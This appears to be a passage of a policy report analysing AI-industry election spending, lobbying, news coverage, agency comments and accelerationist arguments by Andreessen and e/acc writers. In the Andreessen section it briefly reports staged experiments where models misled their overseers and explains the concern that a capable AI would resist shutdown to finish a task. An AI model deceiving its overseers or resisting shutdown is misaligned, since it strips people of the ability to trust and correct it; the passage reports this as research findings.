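Each network has one committee for Democratic candidates and one for Republicans. NDTV Profit notes that both networks promote AI and rely largely on money from technology. Their contest is therefore between two parts of the industry, one of them allied with people who worry about AI safety, rather than between the industry and its critics. Of the Cato Institute's four categories, the contest best fits the one in which a few pay and another few gain.

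The common complaint that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", as Brendan Steinhauser put it to POGO, is too strong. Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a group that presses for safeguards. POGO itself noted that some of the companies favour more oversight, and by then Public First was spending tens of millions of dollars.

### Why the published totals disagree

Some published totals for election money include pledges, which donors can withdraw. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments early in the campaign. *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* reported that technology companies had pledged at least $265 million to super PACs by summer 2026. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said in October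 that he would not give again.

Money spent is a better measure, although the counts differ even here. After the November elections, NDTV Profit put Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at more than $63 million. The second figure is Public First's own. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), a tally by a little-known website of filings with the Federal Election Commission up to 11 November, has the order the other way round:

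| | Lighter regulation | Stronger regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on federal candidates | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big, $19.7 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, $18.9 million |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission, $16.3 million | Defending Our Values PAC, $7.9 million |
| Money passed to other committees, not counted above | $47.0 million | $4.3 million |

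Much of the difference probably comes from what each count includes. PaidForPolitics tracks spending for or against federal candidates, so it would miss the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Spending on state races and issue advertisements could also explain some of the gap for Public First. Adding the $47.0 million would overcorrect, because a network's main committee often passes money to affiliates that then spend it. The tally lists no direct spending by Leading the Future's main committee.

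The tally may also have missed some filings. It records $2.3 million from American Mission for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, while NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million from the whole network. Since neither total is exact, the records do not establish which network spent more on the elections, but they do show that the two spent similar amounts.

### The Bores primary

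The largest direct clash was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, lost the race. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

The side that spent more lost, so money alone cannot explain the result, and the race is not proof that industry money defeats supporters of regulation. Attacks may work better than praise, or the first $8 million may have hurt him and the next $15 million may have come too late or been spent too clumsily to repair the damage. He may also have been likely to lose from the start, because several well-known Democrats entered the race, including Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and Micah Lasher, whom the retiring congressman Jerrold Nadler had endorsed.

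The effect of the money would be easier to estimate with polls from before and after each wave of advertising, or with a similar race without advertising. The outcome of a single primary with heavy spending on both sides isn't enough, because the two networks could have had large effects that mostly cancelled out, or almost no effect at all.

Leading the Future may have cared less about winning the seat than about deterring other legislators. A legislator elsewhere who is thinking of sponsoring a similar bill now knows that it could attract $8 million in hostile advertising, but also $15 million in support. If the aim was to frighten people away from regulation, the campaign also provoked some opposition. NDTV Profit reports that the campaign against Bores mobilised safety advocates, and the staff protests that ended Brockman's second donation came after it.

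Spending on Bores's race also distorts the overall figures, because it made up more than half of the total PaidForPolitics recorded for stronger regulation. Without his race, that side spent about $11.8 million on federal candidates and the other side about $27.8 million, more than twice as much. In the average race that the AI networks entered, a candidate was therefore much more likely to see spending from Leading the Future than from Public First.

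### Advertisements that leave out AI

Political committees often campaign on whatever subject will move voters, even if their donors care about a different one. In 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and Andreessen Horowitz, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Its advertisements attacked her honesty and did not mention cryptocurrency.

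Some of Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for his earlier job at Palantir, a data company whose software American immigration authorities use. Bores said he had left because of the company's work for those authorities. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, backed Leading the Future.

Such an advertisement cannot make viewers underrate the dangers of AI, because it does not discuss AI. It is an example of Kaufmann's change of subject, since voters who wanted strict AI rules could have turned against Bores over immigration. Counting every campaign dollar as spending on persuasion about AI therefore overstates that spending.

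Meta has concentrated on state politics. It created the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in several states, and a California committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. According to a *New York Times* report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Meta allocated $65 million to electing state officials friendly to AI in 2026. That is more than either national network is known to have spent, though Meta may not have spent the full amount.

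State races usually cost far less than races for Congress, so the same money can matter more there. States have also written most of the American AI laws that the industry objects to. If money does shape those laws, Meta's state committees are more likely to have influenced them than the better-known spending on congressional races. Federal totals don't include what those committees spend.

### What the November results can show

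Leading the Future had a much higher win rate than Public First in November. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won (85 percent), with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won (59 percent).

Both networks claimed success, but their win rates do not measure influence. NDTV Profit notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates held or sought safe seats. The group's larger beneficiaries included sitting House members such as Ritchie Torres, Joseph Morelle and Rob Menendez, and usually more than nine in ten House members who seek re-election win.

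If campaign money had no effect, a network that backed 38 candidates who each had a 97 percent chance of winning and 10 who had an even chance would average about 42 winners out of 48. A network that backed four of the safe candidates and 13 in even races would average about 10 out of 17. These mixes of races are invented, but the totals are very close to the real results, so the difference in success rates could arise entirely from the choice of races. The real mix of safe and close races is not known precisely enough to rule this out. A network could also raise its success rate by giving to people who are certain to win.

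Contested races would be more informative, but they provide little evidence. According to PaidForPolitics, the networks put little of their money into general elections with a declared winner, with $6.8 million on the side of lighter regulation and $1.1 million on the other. The share that went to winners was 69 percent for the first and 77 percent for the second, the reverse of the order of the success rates. With only $1.1 million spent, one or two races could easily change the second share, so this does not establish that Public First did better either.

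Most of the money went into primaries, since one party is often strong enough in a district that its nominee will win in November. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat whom Public First supported, narrowly won her primary against a challenger from the left. The race was close enough that the money may have decided it, but so may many other factors. The networks also had failures, such as the defeat of Leading the Future's candidate Graham in the Senate race in a strongly Republican state, one of the year's biggest surprises.

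Two of Public First's winners, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had each helped write a major state AI law before they ran for Congress. If they now promote similar laws in Washington, the donations will have helped people who already agreed with the donors, as donations to think tanks often do.

A count of winning candidates also doesn't show whether they agree with the network that supported them. Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat it also backed, expressed concern about AI but stressed innovation and competitiveness.

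Industry money could also have influence that election results don't show. If a senator quietly drops a bill to avoid an expensive campaign, no tally of wins and losses records it. Alex Jacquez, of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, thinks members of Congress will fear angry voters more than money from the AI industry, which is plausible in an election when most voters were wary of AI. But Leading the Future does not need to persuade a majority. AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as the group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out, so 41 senators can stop a bill.

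To detect influence, researchers would have to examine what legislators did. They could compare members' positions before and after the spending, or follow pairs of similar members where only one received help. They could also check whether particular wording in a bill came from a donor. Most of the legislators who won in November 2026 have not yet cast a relevant vote.

### Who outspends whom

The result of the first test depends on which spending is counted. The table below adds up spending from 2025 and 2026, in millions of dollars. It puts Leading the Future, Meta, Amazon and Google on one side and Public First and Anthropic on the other. The division is crude because Google and Amazon do not oppose every AI rule and Anthropic does not support every one.

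| What one counts | Against strict rules | For stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| The two election networks | 54 or more | 63 |
| Also Meta's planned state spending | 119 | 63 |
| Also a tenth of federal lobbying by Meta, Amazon and Google, and all of Anthropic's | 128 | 72 |
| Also the rest of those three companies' lobbying | 210 | 72 |

On the narrowest count, the two sides are about equal, and the supporters of stricter rules may even be ahead. With Meta's state money included, their opponents have nearly twice as much. The gap reaches about three to one only if all lobbying is counted, including Amazon's on drones and Meta's on taxes. The assumption that a tenth of the lobbying concerns AI rules is arbitrary, because no filing gives the true share. The three companies have spent about $91 million on federal lobbying since the beginning of 2025, so each additional tenth adds about $9 million,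 roughly what Anthropic has spent on all its lobbying in the same period.

Opponents of strict rules probably have roughly twice as much money as supporters, a much smaller advantage than the tobacco companies had over their early critics. This estimate depends heavily on Meta's $65 million. If Meta spent only part of it, or spent it mostly on candidates who support modest AI rules, the two sides would be close to even.

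The table omits some larger sums because they have no clear connection to AI policy. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit, and Fairshake spent $166 million on behalf of cryptocurrency. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Politicians may listen to these donors on AI as a result, but the AI networks' own accounts would not show that influence.

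The first test also covers access to officials, where the opponents of strict rules have a clearer advantage. Issue One says the Trump administration has given advisory roles to executives including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Marc Andreessen. It also accuses the White House of sparing Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a July 2026 Senate hearing on child safety. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, runs the federal personnel office. Anthropic, by contrast, spent part of the year in disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department.

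Anthropic still had access. Its lobbyists met officials at the White House and in two departments, and in September it signed the White House accord on self-regulation with OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI. Access also need not result from spending. Trump favoured light regulation of AI for his own reasons, including competition with China, and presidents tend to invite people who agree with them. A different president could reverse this advantage even if the companies' spending stayed the same.

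## What counts of news stories and public comments find

Spending records show how much each side pays, but little about what the public and officials hear. Several groups of researchers have studied the messages directly by coding news stories, counting the people journalists quote, reading Senate testimony and tracing the sources in comments to federal agencies. Their results are relevant to two of the four tests for a reverse failure: whether the industry's message understates the danger, and whether rebuttals fail to reach the audience.

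### Coding news stories for capture

Birhane and colleagues made the most ambitious of these counts. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports on AI regulation, and the team compared what it found with earlier work on tobacco, oil and drug companies. It drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings
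- conflicts of interest, such as officials who own part of a company they regulate
- market influence, such as organising small firms to oppose a rule
- evasion of the law, such as ignoring privacy rules or retaliating against whistleblowers
- influence on knowledge and debate, such as sponsoring events or minimising a product's harms

The team then labelled 100 news stories. It drew 25 at random from a pool its members had collected by hand. For the other 75, it searched for AI policy stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. The team kept only stories from Reuters, rated the most reliable in a comparison of news sites, then narrowed these to 181 relevant ones and sampled 75.

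Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of capture, 79 in the hand-collected stories and 170 in the Reuters stories. Only 11 of the Reuters stories contained none.

The hand-collected stories cannot show how common capture is, because the team chose stories that showed it. Birhane and colleagues' summary for the public obscures this by describing all 100 stories as coming from around the four events. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-collected stories but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24 percent of the hand-collected stories and 5 percent of the Reuters ones.

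Disclosure reports show that companies lobby all the time, so two Reuters stories out of 75 mostly means that reporters rarely consider lobbying worth a story. Counting news reports will therefore miss the quietest kinds of influence. The team also excluded opinion pieces, and with them the outlets that technology investors own or run.

Two team members labelled each story separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 stories, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. Exact agreement is a hard standard when a typical story has two or three labels out of 27, and some of the mismatches were oversights. The 35 stories with no overlap are harder to excuse, because both members used the same definitions. The pairs then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. In one case, a member had treated a partnership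 between the French AI company Mistral and a defence start-up as economic coercion of a government, and the team removed the label. The final count of 249 therefore depends heavily on one team's discussions, and a team with different views might have reached a very different number.

The definition of capture is also broad. Evasion of the law was the second most common group, after influence on debate, and it covers companies that break or stretch antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. A company that breaks a privacy law has not captured it in the usual sense. Birhane and colleagues reply, in effect, that a law nobody enforces is no real constraint. That is true, but one would need to look at the regulator's response to know whether the law went unenforced. The team's headline filter may also have raised this count, because its terms included "antitrust" and the names of nine technology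 companies or their owners.

There is no matching list for the other side. A safety group that lobbied a minister, or a record company that wanted stricter copyright rules, would not appear among the 249 however successful it was. The study therefore can't show that industry dominates the debate. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms change regulation, so their call for policy makers to treat capture as an emergency depends on more than their data.

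### What the commonest arguments attack

The same team found that people in 49 of the 100 stories used arguments to justify what companies or governments were doing. It sorted these arguments into 11 kinds. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.

| Argument | Hand-collected stories (25) | Reuters stories (75) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% | 16% |
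| Red tape | 28% | 11% | 15% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| Inconsistent rules | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Any of the 11 | 52% | 48% | 49% |

Appeals to the national interest, such as the fear of falling behind in an AI race, ranked third. The Reuters column is safer to rely on, but its counts are small. About ten stories contained the innovation argument, and about eight contained the red tape argument.

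None of the 11 arguments is a denial that AI does harm. Most are objections to the cost or suitability of rules, such as the claims that lawmakers misunderstand the technology or that laws differ too much from place to place. Two include a concession that some rules are needed. One of these is a request that governments wait until the technology matures, and the other is an offer of voluntary commitments instead.

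This is closer to the change of subject Kaufmann described than to the tobacco industry's denial that cigarettes cause cancer. A voter who wrongly believes a bill would drive companies abroad has been misled about the bill but has not underrated the risk. Birhane and colleagues did not check whether the arguments were true.

The study may have missed some downplaying of risk. Its list of mechanisms includes hiding or minimising harm, but the words used to filter headlines did not include "risk", "safety" or "harm". Stories about a dangerous product, in which a company would have most reason to play down the danger, were therefore less likely to enter the sample than stories about a summit or an antitrust case.

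### Whom journalists quote and which harms they report

A simpler method is to count the people quoted in news stories, as researchers did with American television before the Iraq war. Birhane and colleagues cite two such counts for AI. In an analysis of 1,000 articles, journalists quoted companies far more than anyone else, and none of the 25 most quoted people and organisations came from civil society. A 2024 study of the *New York Times* by H. Barakat found that 67 percent of quotations came from technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. The newspaper tended to call the industry's people experts and its critics sceptics.

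Companies were quoted about 11 times as often as civil society. The labels may matter as much as the numbers to readers who can't judge an argument themselves.

But the Iraq researchers also recorded whether speakers were sceptical of the policy, while the AI figures record only the speaker's employer. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic count as industry when they warn of catastrophe, as does an executive who calls such warnings science fiction. A newspaper that quoted only company leaders in May 2023, when several of them signed the statement on extinction, could have left its readers more worried. The 67 percent is good evidence that companies have the most influence on how the *Times* explains AI, but weak evidence that its readers hear too little about risk.

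Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, counted the harms mentioned in 31,252 news articles about AI. The articles were published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o, a language model, identified the harms and sorted them into seven categories from an MIT catalogue of AI risks. Its choices matched the researchers' own fairly well in samples they checked by hand.

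By this count, 12,385 of the articles, or about 40 percent, reported at least one harm. The true share may be lower, because the team took some of its search terms from a database of AI failures. The researchers could open only about a sixth of the articles on their list, mainly because of paywalls and dead links, so the result describes free news better than paywalled newspapers.

Among American articles that reported a harm, 37 percent covered social, economic or environmental damage, 31 percent covered deliberate misuse, and 20 percent covered failures and dangerous abilities of AI systems. The last category is the closest to catastrophic risk, but it includes both chatbots with weak safeguards and AI that escapes human control, so the share of stories about catastrophe must be smaller.

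Coverage of harms differed greatly with the outlet's political leaning. The table gives the share of harm-reporting articles that covered each kind of harm, with outlets grouped by their political rating on the website Media Bias Fact Check.

| Harm | Right-biased outlets | Left-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 43.1% | 36.2% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 36.1% | 24.9% |
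| Social, economic and environmental | 25.7% | 36.7% |
| Misinformation | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Right-biased and left-biased outlets often made opposite complaints under the same heading. Under discrimination, right-biased outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of colour, while left-biased ones wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. On the safety of AI systems, right-biased outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control, and left-biased ones more about systems that did not work reliably. The right-biased sample is small, at about 460 articles, but its emphasis on extinction is surprising because opposition to AI rules is strong among Republican politicians.

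These differences recall the Wikisum notes' warning about audiences that hear different things. A rebuttal on mortgage software may be common in one group of outlets and nearly absent from another. But Allaham and colleagues did not record whether an article took a harm seriously, so a column that ridiculed the fear of extinction would count the same as one that shared it.

### Who testified in the Senate

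*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and in one place counts ten of sixteen as industry. But her appendix lists 21 witnesses, and their labels show a more mixed group.

| Leach's label | Number | Witnesses |
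|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Altman; Amodei; executives from IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia; the heads of three smaller AI companies |
| Industry, now or formerly, with another field or as a former employee | 5 | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders |
| Neither | 8 | Four academics, three media representatives, one state official |

All five people in the middle row are known for criticising AI companies or warning about their products. The industry count is 13 of 21 with them and 8 of 21 without them. Even among the eight, the heads of Reality Defender and Deep Media sell tools for detecting faked video and audio, so they had a commercial reason to stress the danger of fakes.

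Leach grouped passages of testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies developing it are defending American values. In her best example, Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that its current systems could not do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that caveat.

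Senators would be applying the double standard on Kaufmann's list if they accepted hopes as proof of benefit but asked for firm evidence of harm. Leach documents well that they accepted hopes as proof of benefit, but she does not compare this with how they treated claims of harm.

Her evidence that these ideas passed from industry to senators is weaker. She quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. The largest figure for AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. People who fear AI are often optimistic about what it could be worth, since a system powerful enough to be dangerous would also be powerful enough to be useful.

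The leading witnesses did not deny the risk either. Altman told the senators that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world. Leach's main complaint is about remedies. Blumenthal dismissed a pause as something that would not happen, and Leach concludes that neither he nor Altman would consider rules to slow the technology or limit the companies' power. That goes too far. At the first hearing, Altman proposed licensing the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a licensing plan, though Congress passed neither proposal.

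Leach's claim that talk of future benefits pushed aside some present harms, such as scams against older people, is better supported, though two of the six hearings dealt with the damage AI might do to journalism and with faked election material. On the third test, the critics sat at the same table as the companies and answered questions from the same senators, so the senators heard their rebuttals. Leach had no way to measure what the senators believed afterwards.

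### Who brings evidence to federal agencies

A federal agency that proposes a rule must generally let anyone comment in writing and consider the comments before it decides. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes how well-resourced participants can exploit this process by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match or check, which she calls information capture. This is a natural worry with AI because companies know the most about the technology.

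Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed the citations in 2,664 public comments on AI. The comments came from 40 federal dockets, the files in which agencies collect responses to a proposed rule or a request for information, though one of the paper's models groups the comments into 26. The researchers used language models to extract the citations, and sorted them into research, legal sources, government documents and websites. They then compared six types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for organisations that commented more than once.

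| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The last column multiplies each ratio by the model's estimate for a business, about four citations. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did (7.84 times in the paper's text, 8.16 in one of its figures). Businesses cited about 32 government documents, 17 research articles and 6 legal sources for every 100 websites.

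In comments of equal length, businesses cited less technical evidence than every other kind of organisation, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trying to swamp regulators with it. This comparison does not quite settle the matter, because swamping depends on the total amount. By the same model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business that wrote twice as much as a university would cite about as many sources. But the totals point the same way. Of roughly 3,800 research works that the paper attributes to organisations, universities and civil society groups cited 64 percent, while businesses and trade associations together cited 31 percent.

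Trade associations cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as businesses did and government documents about 2.3 times as often, but they cited research at nearly the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with firms speaking from experience and their associations arguing with agencies in legal terms. If so, a study of companies' own comments alone would miss much of the industry's case. An argument built on statutes and official documents is also more likely to concern an agency's powers, or how a rule fits with existing law, than a product's dangers. That would match the arguments in the Reuters stories, though nobody has read the associations' comments to check.

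These categories do not neatly match the two sides of the AI debate. A bank, a hospital chain and OpenAI would all count as businesses, and trade associations include record companies that want stricter rules for AI developers. A think tank that takes money from technology companies would presumably count as civil society, along with safety advocates. The automated method also sorted only 84 percent of a test sample into the right industry.

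Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning that they keep a range of policy options open, because they cite many kinds of evidence. The label is too generous because the researchers did not record what any comment argued for. A group that cited 40 studies, all chosen to support one conclusion, would still count as an honest broker, and so would the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model.

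The paper also tests whether companies rely on evidence they produced themselves, as food companies did in an earlier study of public health consultations. Over half of the commenters examined cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them made 55 percent of these citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. According to the paper's table, 40 percent of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with 16 percent for businesses. This contradicts the paper's discussion section, which says that businesses most often refer to their own research.

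When businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations. The pattern resembles a finding about tobacco, where opponents of federal rules relied more than supporters did on sources that were not peer-reviewed or had conflicts of interest. But unreviewed papers are common in AI, and made up 42 percent of all the research that commenters cited.

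Tran and colleagues think businesses' sparse citations clash with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a possible delay tactic. This is a guess, because the study did not check whether the businesses that cited little were the ones asking for more evidence. The criticism would be fair for any single company that did both.

On the second test, counting citations can miss the easiest way for a company to mislead regulators, which is to leave out what its unpublished tests found. A company can do that in a short comment with no references. The result on the third test is clearer. Critics of industry, or at least universities and civil society groups, get plenty of evidence into the official record, but it is less clear what officials do with it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public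 comments came with no change to the binding text. Earlier studies found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters did. Most of the AI dockets have not yet produced a rule, so nobody can say which pattern they will follow.

### Comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what a national AI plan should include, and it received more than 10,000 comments. Tran and colleagues' collection probably includes some of these, because part of it came from the federal office that gathered the responses. But their methods exclude most ordinary people. They started with 13,698 comments and dropped 10,452 for being shorter than two pages. Individuals had written at least 8,327 of those. They also dropped form letters, and they reproduce two nearly identical examples that accuse OpenAI and Google of seeking special exceptions from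 copyright law. One is from an artist in the animation industry and the other is from the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment.

The exclusions make sense for a study of citations, because short letters contain little evidence and mass campaigns seem to have little effect on final rules. But with these exclusions, the study cannot compare the companies' views with those of the members of the public who wrote in.

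A count that grouped the companies' own submissions under "business" would hide their differences over risk. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, arguing that this was necessary to stay ahead of China. Its submission combined several of the arguments in the Reuters stories. Anthropic wrote that its latest model had become worryingly better at some tasks relevant to biological weapons, and asked the government to improve its ability to test models for such dangers.

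Counting citations or sorting comments by theme cannot show whether a company's submission was more reassuring than its technical reports, as Exxon's newspaper advertisements were. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Making this comparison for OpenAI would mean checking whether its advice to the White House left out that warning.

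The finished plan, published in July 2025, opened with a promise to remove red tape and burdensome regulation. It also called for the government to test advanced models for national security risks and to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Companies had asked for both kinds of measure, but the administration had been hostile to AI regulation before anyone commented, so one cannot tell from the match between the comments and the plan who influenced whom.

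## Accelerationist writing and the media that carry it

The public is more likely to meet the case against AI rules in an essay, a podcast or an advertisement than in comments to federal agencies. The best-known versions come from accelerationists, who think that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that most calls for restraint do harm. They sometimes deny that a danger exists and sometimes argue that delay would do more harm than the danger, and the two claims are easy to confuse. Readers who accept the denial will rate the risk lower, but those who accept only the argument about delay may oppose the rules without changing their view of the risk.

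### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen, of the venture capital firm a16z, published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) a week after the heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports that he told an interviewer a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, so he was writing at least partly for lawmakers. He rejects four common fears about AI, accepts a fifth, and adds a danger of his own.

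| Danger | Andreessen's answer | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | AI is code, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill | Denial |
| Harmful output damages society | Limits on what AI may say will grow into censorship | The remedy is worse |
| Mass unemployment | New technology has always led to more jobs at higher wages | Denial |
| Crippling inequality | Sellers profit most by reaching everybody, so everybody gets the technology | Denial |
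| Criminals and terrorists use AI | True, but existing laws and defensive AI can deal with it | Accepts the danger |
| China comes to dominate AI | This is the greatest risk of all | Delay costs more |

Andreessen argues that AI will not wipe out humanity because it is mathematics that people own and control, evolution never prepared it to fight for survival, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But most researchers who worry about losing control of AI do not think it has to be alive. A chess program wants nothing in Andreessen's sense, yet it will take an opponent's queen because doing so helps it win. These researchers worry that a far more capable system with an ordinary task would similarly resist being switched off, because it could not finish the task afterwards. One can doubt that anybody will build such a system, but whether it would be alive has little bearing on the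 risk.

Andreessen also asks what result would prove the fear wrong. That was a fair complaint in June 2023, but researchers have since made part of the question testable. In December 2024, Anthropic and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, each reported staged experiments in which models misled the people overseeing them. The settings were contrived, and the results do not show how models behave elsewhere, but they bear on whether a program can act as though it had goals, which he had ruled out by definition.

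Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated a copy of the essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone either, but he thinks Andreessen called his opponents a cult instead of answering the question. Jacobs also noticed that the essay first describes AI as a tutor with infinite compassion and later as only code. Andreessen could reply that "compassion" describes how the tutor talks to a child, not anything it feels. By the same reasoning, a machine could do harm without feeling malice, so comparing AI to a toaster is not reassuring.

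Andreessen's essay shows some of Kaufmann's marks of threat inflation in reverse, but not all of them. He applies a double standard when he demands a falsifiable hypothesis from people who fear catastrophe but offers none for his own prediction that AI will help people cure all diseases. However, he does not take the most comforting view on every question, since he concedes without argument that AI will help terrorists. The economics blog Marginal Revolution highlighted that concession when it recommended the essay in *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023).

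Andreessen's argument about jobs starts from ordinary economics. Cheaper production leaves people with money to spend on other things, and somebody has to make those things. The argument has held through earlier waves of machinery, but whether it holds for AI depends on whether people will still do the new work better or more cheaply than machines can. His later answer is comparative advantage, the principle that even a party who is worse at everything has something worth trading. That principle shows the trade is worthwhile, but not that the weaker party will earn enough to live on.

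In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen spends less time denying particular dangers than blaming people who would slow technology down. He lists "existential risk" with sustainability, tech ethics and risk management as names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign". He writes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* goes slightly beyond his words, since he wrote about deceleration, not regulation, though he probably counts most regulation as deceleration.

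Whether the argument from delay works depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive, so by this rough calculation the delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million can reject the delay because it couldn't reduce the risk by that much, but someone who puts it at 5 percent can reject the delay only if they also believe it would barely reduce the risk.

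So the argument from delay still needs either a denial of catastrophic risk or a reason why waiting would not help. Andreessen had supplied both in June, giving as his reason that China would carry on regardless. Present harms are different because they don't involve such an enormous loss. A medical AI system could easily save enough lives to outweigh its errors, in which case delaying it would do more harm than releasing it.

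Andreessen could take his views to Congress directly. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) describes him as having the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and as a star guest at Schumer's AI forum the following week. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was also on the guest list, so senators could hear the other side there.

### Effective accelerationism

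Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a joke mocking effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can and often prioritize AI risk. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates e/acc's public launch to May 2022. E/acc's two founders used the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord, and Andreessen put both at the top of the manifesto's list of "patron saints".

The main text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), starts from physics. Its writers claim that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive examples. They then borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. They argue that regulation slows progress by making companies and products more alike.

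Fisher's theorem describes a population that survives its failures. If ten firms try ten designs and one fails, the other nine carry on, perhaps having learned something. If each design has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the ten together have nearly a 10 percent chance, and nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Verdon, the man behind Beff Jezos, conceded that more variety increases the potential for both harm and gain, according to an informal transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He did not discuss harms that would prevent any further attempts.

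The e/acc writers are much franker about extinction than Andreessen. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to move into other materials in order to reach the stars. They write that readers have "no need to worry" about unconscious superintelligence because conscious forms will have a thermodynamic advantage. Physics does not guarantee this, since a forest fire releases energy very effectively and has no mind. One reader replied beneath the post with the analogy of a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because the patient's nutrients will return to the ecosystem. This is a fair objection to deriving what people should want from what the universe tends to do.

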